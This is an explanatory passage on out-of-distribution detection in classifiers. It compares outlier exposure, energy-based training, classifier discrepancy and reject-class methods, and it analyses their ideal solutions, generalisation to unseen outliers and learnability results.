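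Lee and colleagues had already used the outlier term in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples*. Their outliers were artificial images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced these with large collections of real images. They also suggest using the class frequencies as the target instead of the uniform distribution when some classes are much more common than others, but the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

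### The gradient on an outlier

The effect of the outlier term is easiest to see in its gradient on the logits. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the loss for one outlier is

$$\ell = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to $z_k$ is the softmax probability $p_k$, and the derivative of the second is $1/K$, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}.$$

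Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the logits of the others.

Suppose a classifier with four classes gives an outlier the probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The loss is the average of 0.11, 3.00, 3.51 and 3.91, which is 2.63, compared with a minimum of 1.39. The gradient with respect to the logits is (0.65, −0.20, −0.22, −0.23). Subtracting this gradient directly from the logits would lower the top probability from 0.90 to 0.79 and the loss to 2.11. In practice, training changes the logits by changing the network's weights.

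An ID image of the first class with the same prediction would have the gradient (−0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Even with $\lambda = 0.5$, the outlier pushes the first logit down more than three times as hard as the ID image pushes it up. If the network represented the two images identically, it could not raise the logit for one and lower it for the other. Lowering both losses requires features that differ between ID images and outliers, so how well training can work depends on how much the two distributions overlap.

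The outlier loss measures how even the whole prediction is, while MSP uses only the top probability. A prediction of (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of 2.66, slightly more than the 2.63 of the example above, although its top probability is only 0.49. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained with outlier exposure detects OOD images better if the score also measures evenness, using the negative of the same cross-entropy instead of MSP. The average OOD-positive FPR95 fell from 9.50 to 9.04 percent on CIFAR-10, from 38.50 to 33.31 on CIFAR-100 and from 28.21 to 19.58 on Places365. The improvement was generally larger with more classes, perhaps because MSP then ignores more of the prediction.

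Adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the components of the gradient with respect to the logits always add up to zero. Outlier exposure therefore controls the differences between logits but not their overall level, which affects scores such as energy.

### One training step

In the standard CIFAR setup, each training step uses 128 labelled ID images and 256 auxiliary outliers. The network computes logits for all 384 images. The total loss is the average ordinary loss over the ID images plus $\lambda$ times the average outlier loss over the outliers. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this total, and the optimiser uses it to update all the network's weights.

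Hendrycks and colleagues define an epoch as one pass through the ID data, however many outliers are available. One epoch on the 50,000 CIFAR training images takes 391 steps. Ten epochs draw about a million outliers, which is consistent with their remark that they often used only around 1 percent of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Training is therefore short. Liu and colleagues trained with their energy loss for the same number of epochs, with the same batch sizes, and needed about six minutes on one GPU.

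Early in their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and 1.0 for text, aiming to leave classification accuracy nearly unchanged. They tuned these values on artificial validation outliers, including random noise, averages of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the error rate from 5.16 to 5.27 percent.

Training with outliers from the start worked even better than fine-tuning. It gave an FPR95 of 6.15 percent, compared with 9.50 percent for fine-tuning, and a CIFAR-10 error rate of 4.26 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned in their main experiments because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more GPU memory. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) give another practical reason in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*: people more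 often want to add OOD detection to a classifier they already use.

Training from scratch can also fail. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried it on about 10,000 photographs of diseased apple leaves, but training did not converge stably. Shah had to start from a trained classifier, reduce the learning rate and begin with a period of ordinary classification training. A high learning rate combined with a large $\lambda$ made the network give nearly uniform predictions even for ID images. Outlier exposure can fail this way because uniform predictions for every image minimise the outlier term.

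### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on eight or nine sets of outliers not used in training. For SVHN, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, they trained Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, then fine-tuned copies of them with outlier exposure for 10 epochs. For Places365, they fine-tuned an existing ResNet-18 for 5 epochs. The table gives averages over the test sets and 10 runs, with MSP as the score and OOD images as the positive class.

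| ID dataset | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

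Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, the larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes. They also removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, although other pictures of the CIFAR classes could remain.

These improvements were large, and some came on test outliers that were very different from the training outliers. For example, the SVHN house-number classifier was trained with only natural images as outliers, but its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4 to 0.3 percent.

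The averages also include artificial images, which can make outlier exposure look better or worse. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 are artificial, two made of pixel noise and one of computer-generated blobs. Outlier exposure lowered the average FPR95 on the other five only from 70.0 to 53.3 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, the artificial images were harder to detect than the others, and outlier exposure lowered the average on the other five sets from 65.3 to 3.5 percent.

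Outlier exposure helped much less when the test outliers closely resembled the ID classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, FPR95 fell only from 64.9 to 62.1 percent, and AUROC rose from 75.4 to 75.7 percent. For a classifier trained on the 365 classes of Places365, one test set contained 69 other kinds of scene, and FPR95 on it barely changed, from 87.3 to 87.5 percent. This was an early sign that outlier exposure could struggle with full-size photographs, hundreds of known classes and new classes of the same general kind.

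Similarity between the training classes and the outliers is not always a barrier, at least with images of 64 by 64 pixels. Tiny ImageNet has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, and outlier exposure lowered a Tiny ImageNet classifier's FPR95 on images from the other 800 from 67.3 to 11.6 percent. However, the Tiny ImageNet images are cropped around the labelled object, and Hendrycks and colleagues could crop the test outliers in the same way only where the necessary information existed. This difference may have made some of the outliers easier to detect.

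### Artificial outliers, density models and text

To compare real photographs with artificial outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' GAN method with its default settings. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each test set, but Hendrycks and colleagues used a single network for all of them. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3 percent for an ordinary classifier and 37.3 percent after training with the GAN. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real photographs reduced FPR95 to 11.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 66.6, 66.2 and 49.0 percent.

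The GAN raised AUROC slightly on both datasets. But the comparison is still strong evidence in favour of real photographs, because the network in the last step had already benefited from the GAN. ID images distorted with noise worked even less well as outliers. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

The same approach works with models that have no classes. PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image is, and one would expect a model trained on CIFAR-10 to find house numbers improbable. Instead it rated them as more probable than CIFAR-10 images, giving an AUROC of 15.8 percent, far below chance. For this model, Hendrycks and colleagues used the loss

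$$\max\{0,\; n + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and nll is the negative log-likelihood. The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the ID image by at least one unit per pixel. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC for house numbers to 75.8 percent, although FPR95 was still 86.9 percent.

Text classifiers improved more. With Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers, the false positive rate at 90 percent detection fell from 42.4 to 4.9 percent for a classifier of newsgroup posts, and from 43.5 to 0.8 percent for a classifier of questions.

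### Training the energy instead

Outlier exposure leaves the overall size of the logits free, but Liu and colleagues train it directly through the energy score, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. They add the following term to the ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

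An ID image adds to the loss only if its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier only if its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best values for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference between the two energies, but the energies then did not stabilise.

For an outlier below the margin, the gradient on logit $k$ is $2(m_{\text{out}}-E)\,p_k$. If the outlier in the earlier example has an energy of −10, then with a margin of −5 and a loss weight of 0.1, the gradient is (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Gradient descent then lowers every logit, the top one most. Outlier exposure with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives (0.33, −0.10, −0.11, −0.12), which lowers the top logit and raises the rest.

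The two losses can therefore give opposite results for the same image. Logits of (4, −6, −6, −6) give an energy of −4, so the energy term for an outlier is zero, but the top probability is 99.99 percent and MSP would classify the image as ID. Logits of (20, 20, 20, 20) minimise the outlier exposure loss, but their energy is −21.4, close to the level that Liu and colleagues require of ID images. It makes sense to use each loss with a score that measures the same property.

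In Liu and colleagues' comparison on six test sets, energy training had an average ID-positive FPR95 of 3.32 percent on CIFAR-10, against 8.53 percent for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.55 and 58.10 percent. Both methods used the same auxiliary images, learning rate and batch sizes, but there are reasons to be cautious about the difference. Liu and colleagues trained each energy model only once. More than half of the average improvement on CIFAR-100 came from the house-number test set, where FPR95 fell from 65.91 to 28.97 percent. The average improvement was about 5 points on the other five test sets, compared with 10.6 on all six. Liu and colleagues also scored the outlier exposure network by MSP, and the evenness score might have narrowed the gap.

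In this comparison, the Mahalanobis score beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 without using auxiliary outliers, averaging 54.04 percent. This post-hoc method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. It did much better than both trained methods on textures and resized scenes, but much worse on Places365.

The energy loss's main practical weakness is that its margins depend on the scale of a particular network's logits. Liu and colleagues' example CIFAR-10 image had an energy of −11.19 before fine-tuning. With a margin of −23, its squared penalty is about 139, or 14 after weighting, while its cross-entropy is almost zero. A penalty this large can easily dominate the first training steps. Liu and colleagues found that setting the margin for ID images too low made optimisation difficult and detection worse. Shah set the margins to the original classifier's median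 energies for ID images and outliers, but an energy gap between the two still failed to form when the learning rate was too high.

### Two classifiers that disagree

Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) relies on disagreement between two classifiers. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, Yu and Aizawa (2019) attach both to the same feature extractor and first train them on labelled ID images. The classifiers then agree on most ID images but often disagree on unfamiliar ones because they started from different weights. Fine-tuning increases their disagreement on a set of unlabelled images while both continue to train on the labelled ones.

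The extra loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[H(p_1(x_i)) - H(p_2(x_i))\big]\Big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two predictions, $N$ is the number of unlabelled images and $m$ is 1.2. The entropy $H$ is highest for a uniform prediction and zero for a certain one. The loss therefore trains the first classifier to be unsure and the second to be confident about the same image. On an ID image, the labelled data keep both predictions close together. The OOD score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With four classes, it is 1.5 if one prediction is uniform and the other is certain.

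With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and resized Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, Yu and Aizawa's method had an FPR95 of 1.9 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for ODIN. The unlabelled images used in training were the test images themselves, a mixture of ID and OOD. Yu and Aizawa did not tell the network which were which, but it still adapted to the outliers it would have to detect. The figures are therefore not comparable with those for outlier exposure, which has to detect kinds of outliers it did not see in training.

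Yu and Aizawa also trained with one outlier dataset and tested with another. The detection error, defined as the lowest average of the two error rates over all thresholds, was only 0.5 to 0.7 percent. However, both datasets were small random crops from larger photographs, so this was an easy test of transfer.

MCD has a further problem when outliers are rare, because the margin applies to the average over all unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100, the difference in entropy is at most $\log 100$, or 4.6. If 500 of 9,500 unlabelled images are outliers, they add at most 0.24 to the average. The rest of the 1.2 margin has to come from ID images, so the loss pushes the classifiers to disagree about them too. Yu and Aizawa's measurements fit this explanation. With 9,000 ID images and 9,000 outliers, the average difference in entropy was 0.05 for ID images and 3.08 for outliers. With only 500 outliers,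 the averages were 1.08 and 3.40, and the detection error rose from 0.7 to 3.8 percent.

Fine-tuning also reduced classification accuracy by 5 percent. Yu and Aizawa suggest keeping the original classifier to label ID images, which makes the system slower.

Tamang and colleagues use the same abbreviation, MCD, for the unrelated "maximum confidence difference", which compares the top probabilities of ID images and outliers. They add a term to outlier exposure that encourages a gap between these probabilities.

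### An extra class for outliers

A more obvious way to use auxiliary outliers is to add a class meaning "none of these". The network then has $K+1$ logits, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\big].$$

The probability of the extra class can serve directly as the OOD score. On an outlier, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p_k$ for each known class and $p_{K+1}-1$ for the extra class, so training lowers all the known logits and raises the extra one. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss does not require the known classes to have equal probabilities.

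A classifier with a reject class may learn what the auxiliary images have in common and miss outliers that look different. For example, it might miss a new breed of dog that looks more like a known breed than like the auxiliary images. Outlier exposure has a similar weakness because it also learns from a limited set of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than ordinary ones, even with outlier exposure, but they gave no figures.

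Other comparisons are less clear. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) compares a background class with two losses. The Entropic Open-Set loss makes predictions on unknown images more uniform, much as outlier exposure does, and the Objectosphere loss also keeps the features of those images small. With a ResNet-18, the background class did better than both losses at very low false positive rates, but a scaled version of Objectosphere beat it.

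*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) made a more systematic comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, covering outlier exposure, energy training, an extra class and a separate ID-or-OOD output that shares the classifier's features. These methods gave similar results when trained in exactly the same way. The choice of loss may therefore matter less than the individual papers suggest, and differences in training and scoring could explain much of their disagreement.

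### A comparison on plant diseases

Shah's study of apple leaves seems at first to contradict this, because the extra class did far better than outlier exposure. The ID dataset had 15,675 photographs in five classes, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. All the classifiers used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table shows AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across the five classes.

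| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate output per class, no outliers | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy training | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The ordinary classifier did worse than chance on flowers, so it was generally more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Outlier exposure helped a lot, but its FPR95 on flowers was 84.7 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for energy training. Shah does not say which class counts as positive in these two figures.

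Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it learns from labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy training used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers, so access to data cannot explain the difference between their results and those of the extra class.

The training procedures differed, however. Shah fine-tuned the outlier exposure and energy models from the ordinary leaf classifier, but trained the extra-class model from the ImageNet weights. Those weights came from training on many kinds of objects, which may have made it easier to separate leaves from everything else. The extra-class model also replaced the softmax with an independent yes-or-no output for each class. That change alone raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5 to 79.4 percent without any outliers (second row of the table). The experiment therefore does not show that an extra class is a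 better loss than outlier exposure. A fair test would start all the models from the same weights and use the same type of output.

The leaf classifier's features already contained useful information that MSP did not capture. Shah measured the distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training images. This distance gave an AUROC of 81 percent on flowers before any outlier training and 98 percent after energy training.

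The leaf task is also much easier than ImageNet-1K in one respect. All its known classes are apple leaves, while the auxiliary and test outliers show other things, so a network can do well by learning to recognise an apple leaf. ImageNet-1K has no such simple boundary, because its known classes include many kinds of animals, plants and objects. Shah did not test the harder case of a leaf with a disease outside the known classes.

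## When training on one set of outliers helps with others

The outlier exposure loss is computed only on ID images and auxiliary outliers, so any benefit on other outliers depends on how the network generalises. A good way to separate the effect of the loss from that of generalisation is to work out what a perfect network would do with unlimited training data.

### The ideal solution

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the probability densities of ID images and auxiliary outliers at an image $x$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an ID image with this appearance belongs to class $y$. If the network predicts probabilities $f_y(x)$, the image contributes

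$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log f_y(x)$$

to the outlier exposure objective. This is a cross-entropy with the bracketed terms as weights, and it is smallest when the predictions are proportional to those weights. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the ideal prediction is

$$f_y(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

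Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda$ is 0.5, the label is certain and the two densities, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, are equal. The correct class then gets a probability of $(1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70$. This probability rises to 0.96 if the image is ten times as likely among ID images as among auxiliary outliers, and falls to 0.25 if it is ten times as likely among the outliers. When labels are certain, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the ideal network therefore ranks images by the density ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$.

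Uncertain labels complicate this. An image may be 100 times as likely to be ID as to be an auxiliary outlier, yet its most probable class may have a probability of only 0.6. The ideal network gives this image a top probability of 0.60, so its MSP score marks it as less familiar than the image with equal densities and a certain label. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 reverses the order, because the top probability becomes 0.58 for the image with the uncertain label and 0.25 for the other. The weight $\lambda$ can therefore change which images a detector flags, even with perfect training.

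*AOE* (2026) argues against using uniform labels for outliers. It derives an upper bound on the separation between ID and OOD confidence scores, and concludes that training should regulate the differences between predictions without suppressing them too strongly. Its method softens the network's own predictions on outliers with a learned temperature and uses them as labels. A network that fit these labels perfectly would be more confident about outliers than one that fit uniform labels. With ten classes, if the softened label gave one class a probability of 0.3, a clear outlier would get a top probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Any benefit must therefore come from how real networks learn, perhaps through better features. The upper bound doesn't guarantee this benefit, because it only limits how large the separation can be.

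### Different losses, similar quantities

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is an ID image when it comes from a mixture of ID images and auxiliary outliers:

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

A network trained only to tell the two sets apart would ideally output $q(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that several other methods estimate the same quantity. With an extra class for outliers, the ideal probability of that class is $1 - q(x)$. With energy training, the ideal energy is $q(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-q(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$, which is −14 when $q(x)$ is 0.5 and the margins are −23 and −5. All three therefore rank images the same way.

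Outlier exposure combines $q(x)$ with the confidence of an ordinary classifier. Its ideal top probability is

$$\frac{1}{K} + q(x)\Big[\max_y p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big].$$

If test outliers came from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, $q(x)$ alone would be the best possible score. When the two distributions differ, adding class confidence can help, because it depends less than $q(x)$ does on the choice of auxiliary outliers.

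The experiments agree well with the theory. Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged FPR95 over five combinations of datasets, one of which used a restricted set of ImageNet classes as the ID data. An ordinary classifier accepted 60.83 percent of OOD images on average. The average was between 18.35 and 19.62 percent, depending on the method and score, for outlier exposure, the extra class and a discriminator that shared the classifier's features.

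The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that real training may approach the ideal solution extremely slowly, and that each method can have its own biases. The theorem suggests that the choice of auxiliary outliers matters more than the choice among these losses, but it does not prove that the losses will perform equally well on ImageNet.

It also helps explain why density models can be poor detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking images by probability density is equivalent to using an ideal discriminator between ID images and uniform noise. A discriminator can separate CIFAR-10 images from noise without learning much about how they differ from house numbers, so it is less surprising that PixelCNN++ assigned higher probability to house numbers.

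### Images that neither set covers

If both densities are zero at an image, the image contributes nothing to the objective, so every prediction for it is equally good and the formula for $q(x)$ becomes zero divided by zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers every possible input. Mixing a little uniform noise into a collection of photographs would achieve this in theory. In practice, the noise would almost never look like a photograph, so training on it would help little with unfamiliar photographs.

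Finite training widens the gap. A typical CIFAR run uses about a million auxiliary outliers, so a kind of image that makes up one in ten million of the auxiliary distribution has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing at all, although the ideal solution is well defined for such images.

The density ratio can also be misleading where it is defined. Suppose each image has a single feature, normally distributed with a mean of 0 for ID images and 4 for auxiliary outliers, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A test outlier at −6 is far from both groups but farther from the auxiliary outliers, so its density is about 80 trillion times higher under the ID distribution. The ideal network would accept it as ID with almost complete confidence.

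If the auxiliary outliers instead have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5, they surround the ID images. The test outlier is then about six million times as likely under the auxiliary distribution as under the ID distribution, so the ideal prediction is almost uniform. Auxiliary outliers therefore need to lie on all sides of the ID data, which is easy to arrange with one feature but hard even to check with photographs.

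A real network has to extrapolate to inputs that its training data does not cover. Outlier exposure does not remove the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, where the confidence of a ReLU network approaches 1 far from the training data. For ordinary photographs, whether training on one set of outliers helps with others depends on which features the network has learned.

### Testing the case for generalisation

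The case for outlier exposure rests on three premises. Auxiliary outliers must differ from ID images in ways the network can learn. The network must learn differences that other outliers share, not just quirks of the auxiliary collection. Unseen outliers must also look more like the auxiliary outliers than like ID images in the network's learned features.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks trained with OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the auxiliary outliers. The table shows the ID-positive FPR95 in percent.

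| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from OpenImages | 63.71 | 3.46 | 80.80 | 1.28 |
| Classroom photographs | 50.00 | 0.00 | 78.33 | 0.00 |
| Smooth noise | 65.81 | 0.00 | 70.98 | 0.08 |
| House numbers | 47.87 | 9.58 | 75.50 | 47.36 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44 | 42.33 | 77.43 | 77.42 |
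| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.43 | 54.05 | 80.55 | 84.64 |

The first row supports the premise that the network can distinguish auxiliary outliers from ID images. Classroom photographs are fairly close to the auxiliary set, and the network rejected all of them. It also rejected almost all of the smooth noise, which is far from both training sets. The training therefore generalises to distant outliers, but not reliably, since the CIFAR-100 network still accepted nearly half of the house numbers.

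The CIFAR-100 network accepted just as many of the varied pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images with outlier exposure as without it, which is more troubling. The CIFAR images came from this same collection, so they share its resolution and processing. The network may have learned to recognise shrunken OpenImages photographs by their texture or sharpness, which would not help with images processed like CIFAR. Some of the Tiny Images pictures may also have resembled CIFAR-100 classes, so the result does not prove this explanation.

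*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same general criticism, that models trained this way tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with text. Detection improved significantly when they processed the auxiliary text to resemble the ID text. Without this step, they suggest, the network could use easy cues to satisfy the loss in unintended ways.

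Outliers close to the ID data were the hardest case. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, outlier exposure increased the share of CIFAR-10 images mistaken for ID from 80.55 to 84.64 percent. A separate network trained only to distinguish CIFAR-100 from OpenImages mistook 96.50 percent of them for ID, slightly more than the 95 percent expected by chance. The estimated density ratio was useless here, so the little detection that remained must have come from class confidence.

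Better training might not fix this, because even a perfect estimate of the density ratio would accept CIFAR-10 images if they are more like CIFAR-100 than like OpenImages. Class confidence helps with some outliers but hurts with others, such as house numbers. The separate discriminator accepted only 14.28 percent of the house numbers, compared with 47.36 percent for outlier exposure.

Outlier training can also improve the features on which a classifier bases its confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier and a discriminator together on shared features, but applied no outlier loss to the classifier's own predictions. On CIFAR-10, this classifier's average FPR95 was 29.34 percent, compared with 53.01 percent for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 67.23 and 67.57 percent respectively, so the benefit almost disappeared with more classes.

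Auxiliary outliers that are closer to the ID data do not always improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using only CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) likewise found that outlier exposure improved results on most tests of semantic shift, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It also reports significantly lower accuracy on ID images and under covariate shift. ID accuracy does not always fall, however. On CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 77.16 percent before outlier exposure and 77.19 percent after. Training for uncertainty over a wide range of images can make the network unsure about unusual pictures of known classes, which would explain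 the loss under covariate shift.

### When detection is learnable

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that if OOD data can be anything, no finite training procedure can guarantee detection of every OOD input. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out which restrictions make detection possible.

In their setting, an algorithm receives labelled ID images but no OOD images. The possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions are known in advance, but the pair the algorithm will face is not. Detection is learnable if, as the number of ID images grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error at a rate that holds for every possible pair.

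Overlapping distributions can make this impossible. Suppose some images could come from either distribution, and ID labels are certain. A detector can avoid all errors on ID images by classifying them perfectly and flagging nothing, or on OOD images by flagging everything, but it can't do both. The best compromise depends on how common OOD images are and where they overlap with ID images, neither of which can be learned from ID training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on how common OOD images are.

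Ruling out overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is still not enough to make detection learnable. A finite set of ID images leaves gaps, and an unseen image in a gap could belong to either distribution. Fang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the detectors, detection is not learnable if every pair of non-overlapping distributions is possible. These conditions include a finite VC dimension, which limits how many points the detectors can divide into ID and OOD in every possible way, and at least one detector that accepts infinitely many different inputs as ID. Neural networks with suitable activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension.

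For fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the finiteness condition. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. A network could eventually learn by memorising every ID image and flagging everything else, but this has no practical value.

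A gap between the two distributions is a more useful assumption. If every OOD image is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ID image, a detector can safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training image. With enough training images, it will accept nearly all new ID images. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector learns successfully in this case if the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable.

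*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable in more cases when the necessary sample size can depend on the unknown distribution than when it must be known in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size can depend on the distribution | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
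| No overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap larger than $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a density that changes smoothly for ID or OOD data | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region with a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

The basic procedure rejects every image that could be OOD under at least one pair of distributions consistent with the training data. If the assumptions hold, it never accepts an OOD image, so its performance depends only on how many ID images it rejects.

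These results do not guarantee good detection on ImageNet. If ID images fill a $d$-dimensional ball uniformly and $\tau$ is half its radius, the region within $\tau$ of one training image covers at most $1/2^d$ of the ball. Accepting 95 percent of ID images therefore takes at least $0.95 \times 2^d$ training images, so the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K are enough for at most 20 dimensions. Real photographs have more structure than a uniform ball, which makes learning easier, but the calculation shows that a gap alone does not help much.

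The relevant distance is also measured in the network's features. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of separated datasets, but two datasets can be separate in principle while a particular network represents many of their images almost identically. The detector that accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals clearly had no usable gap in its features.

Adding auxiliary outliers is not enough to avoid the impossibility theorems. Fang and colleagues define an algorithm as any rule that turns ID training data into a detector, and a rule that also uses a fixed set of auxiliary images meets this definition. The auxiliary images can help only if the possible test outliers are restricted, for example to those that resemble the auxiliary images.

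### The distance between auxiliary and test outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure this resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Suppose the auxiliary outliers are equally likely to be at 0 or 2, and the test outliers are equally likely to be at 1 or 5. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 gives an average distance of 2, while moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 1 gives 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.

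If $L$ is the most that the outlier loss can change when an image moves by one unit, then the average loss on test outliers can exceed the average loss on auxiliary outliers by at most $L$ times this distance. With high probability, a network trained by outlier exposure therefore satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \min\big[R_{\text{in}} + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}\big] + \lambda L\, W(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{aux}}) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

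Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected ID loss plus $\lambda$ times the expected loss on test outliers, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of ID images and auxiliary outliers. The minimum is over all networks of the chosen type. The proof also requires bounded losses and limits on network complexity.

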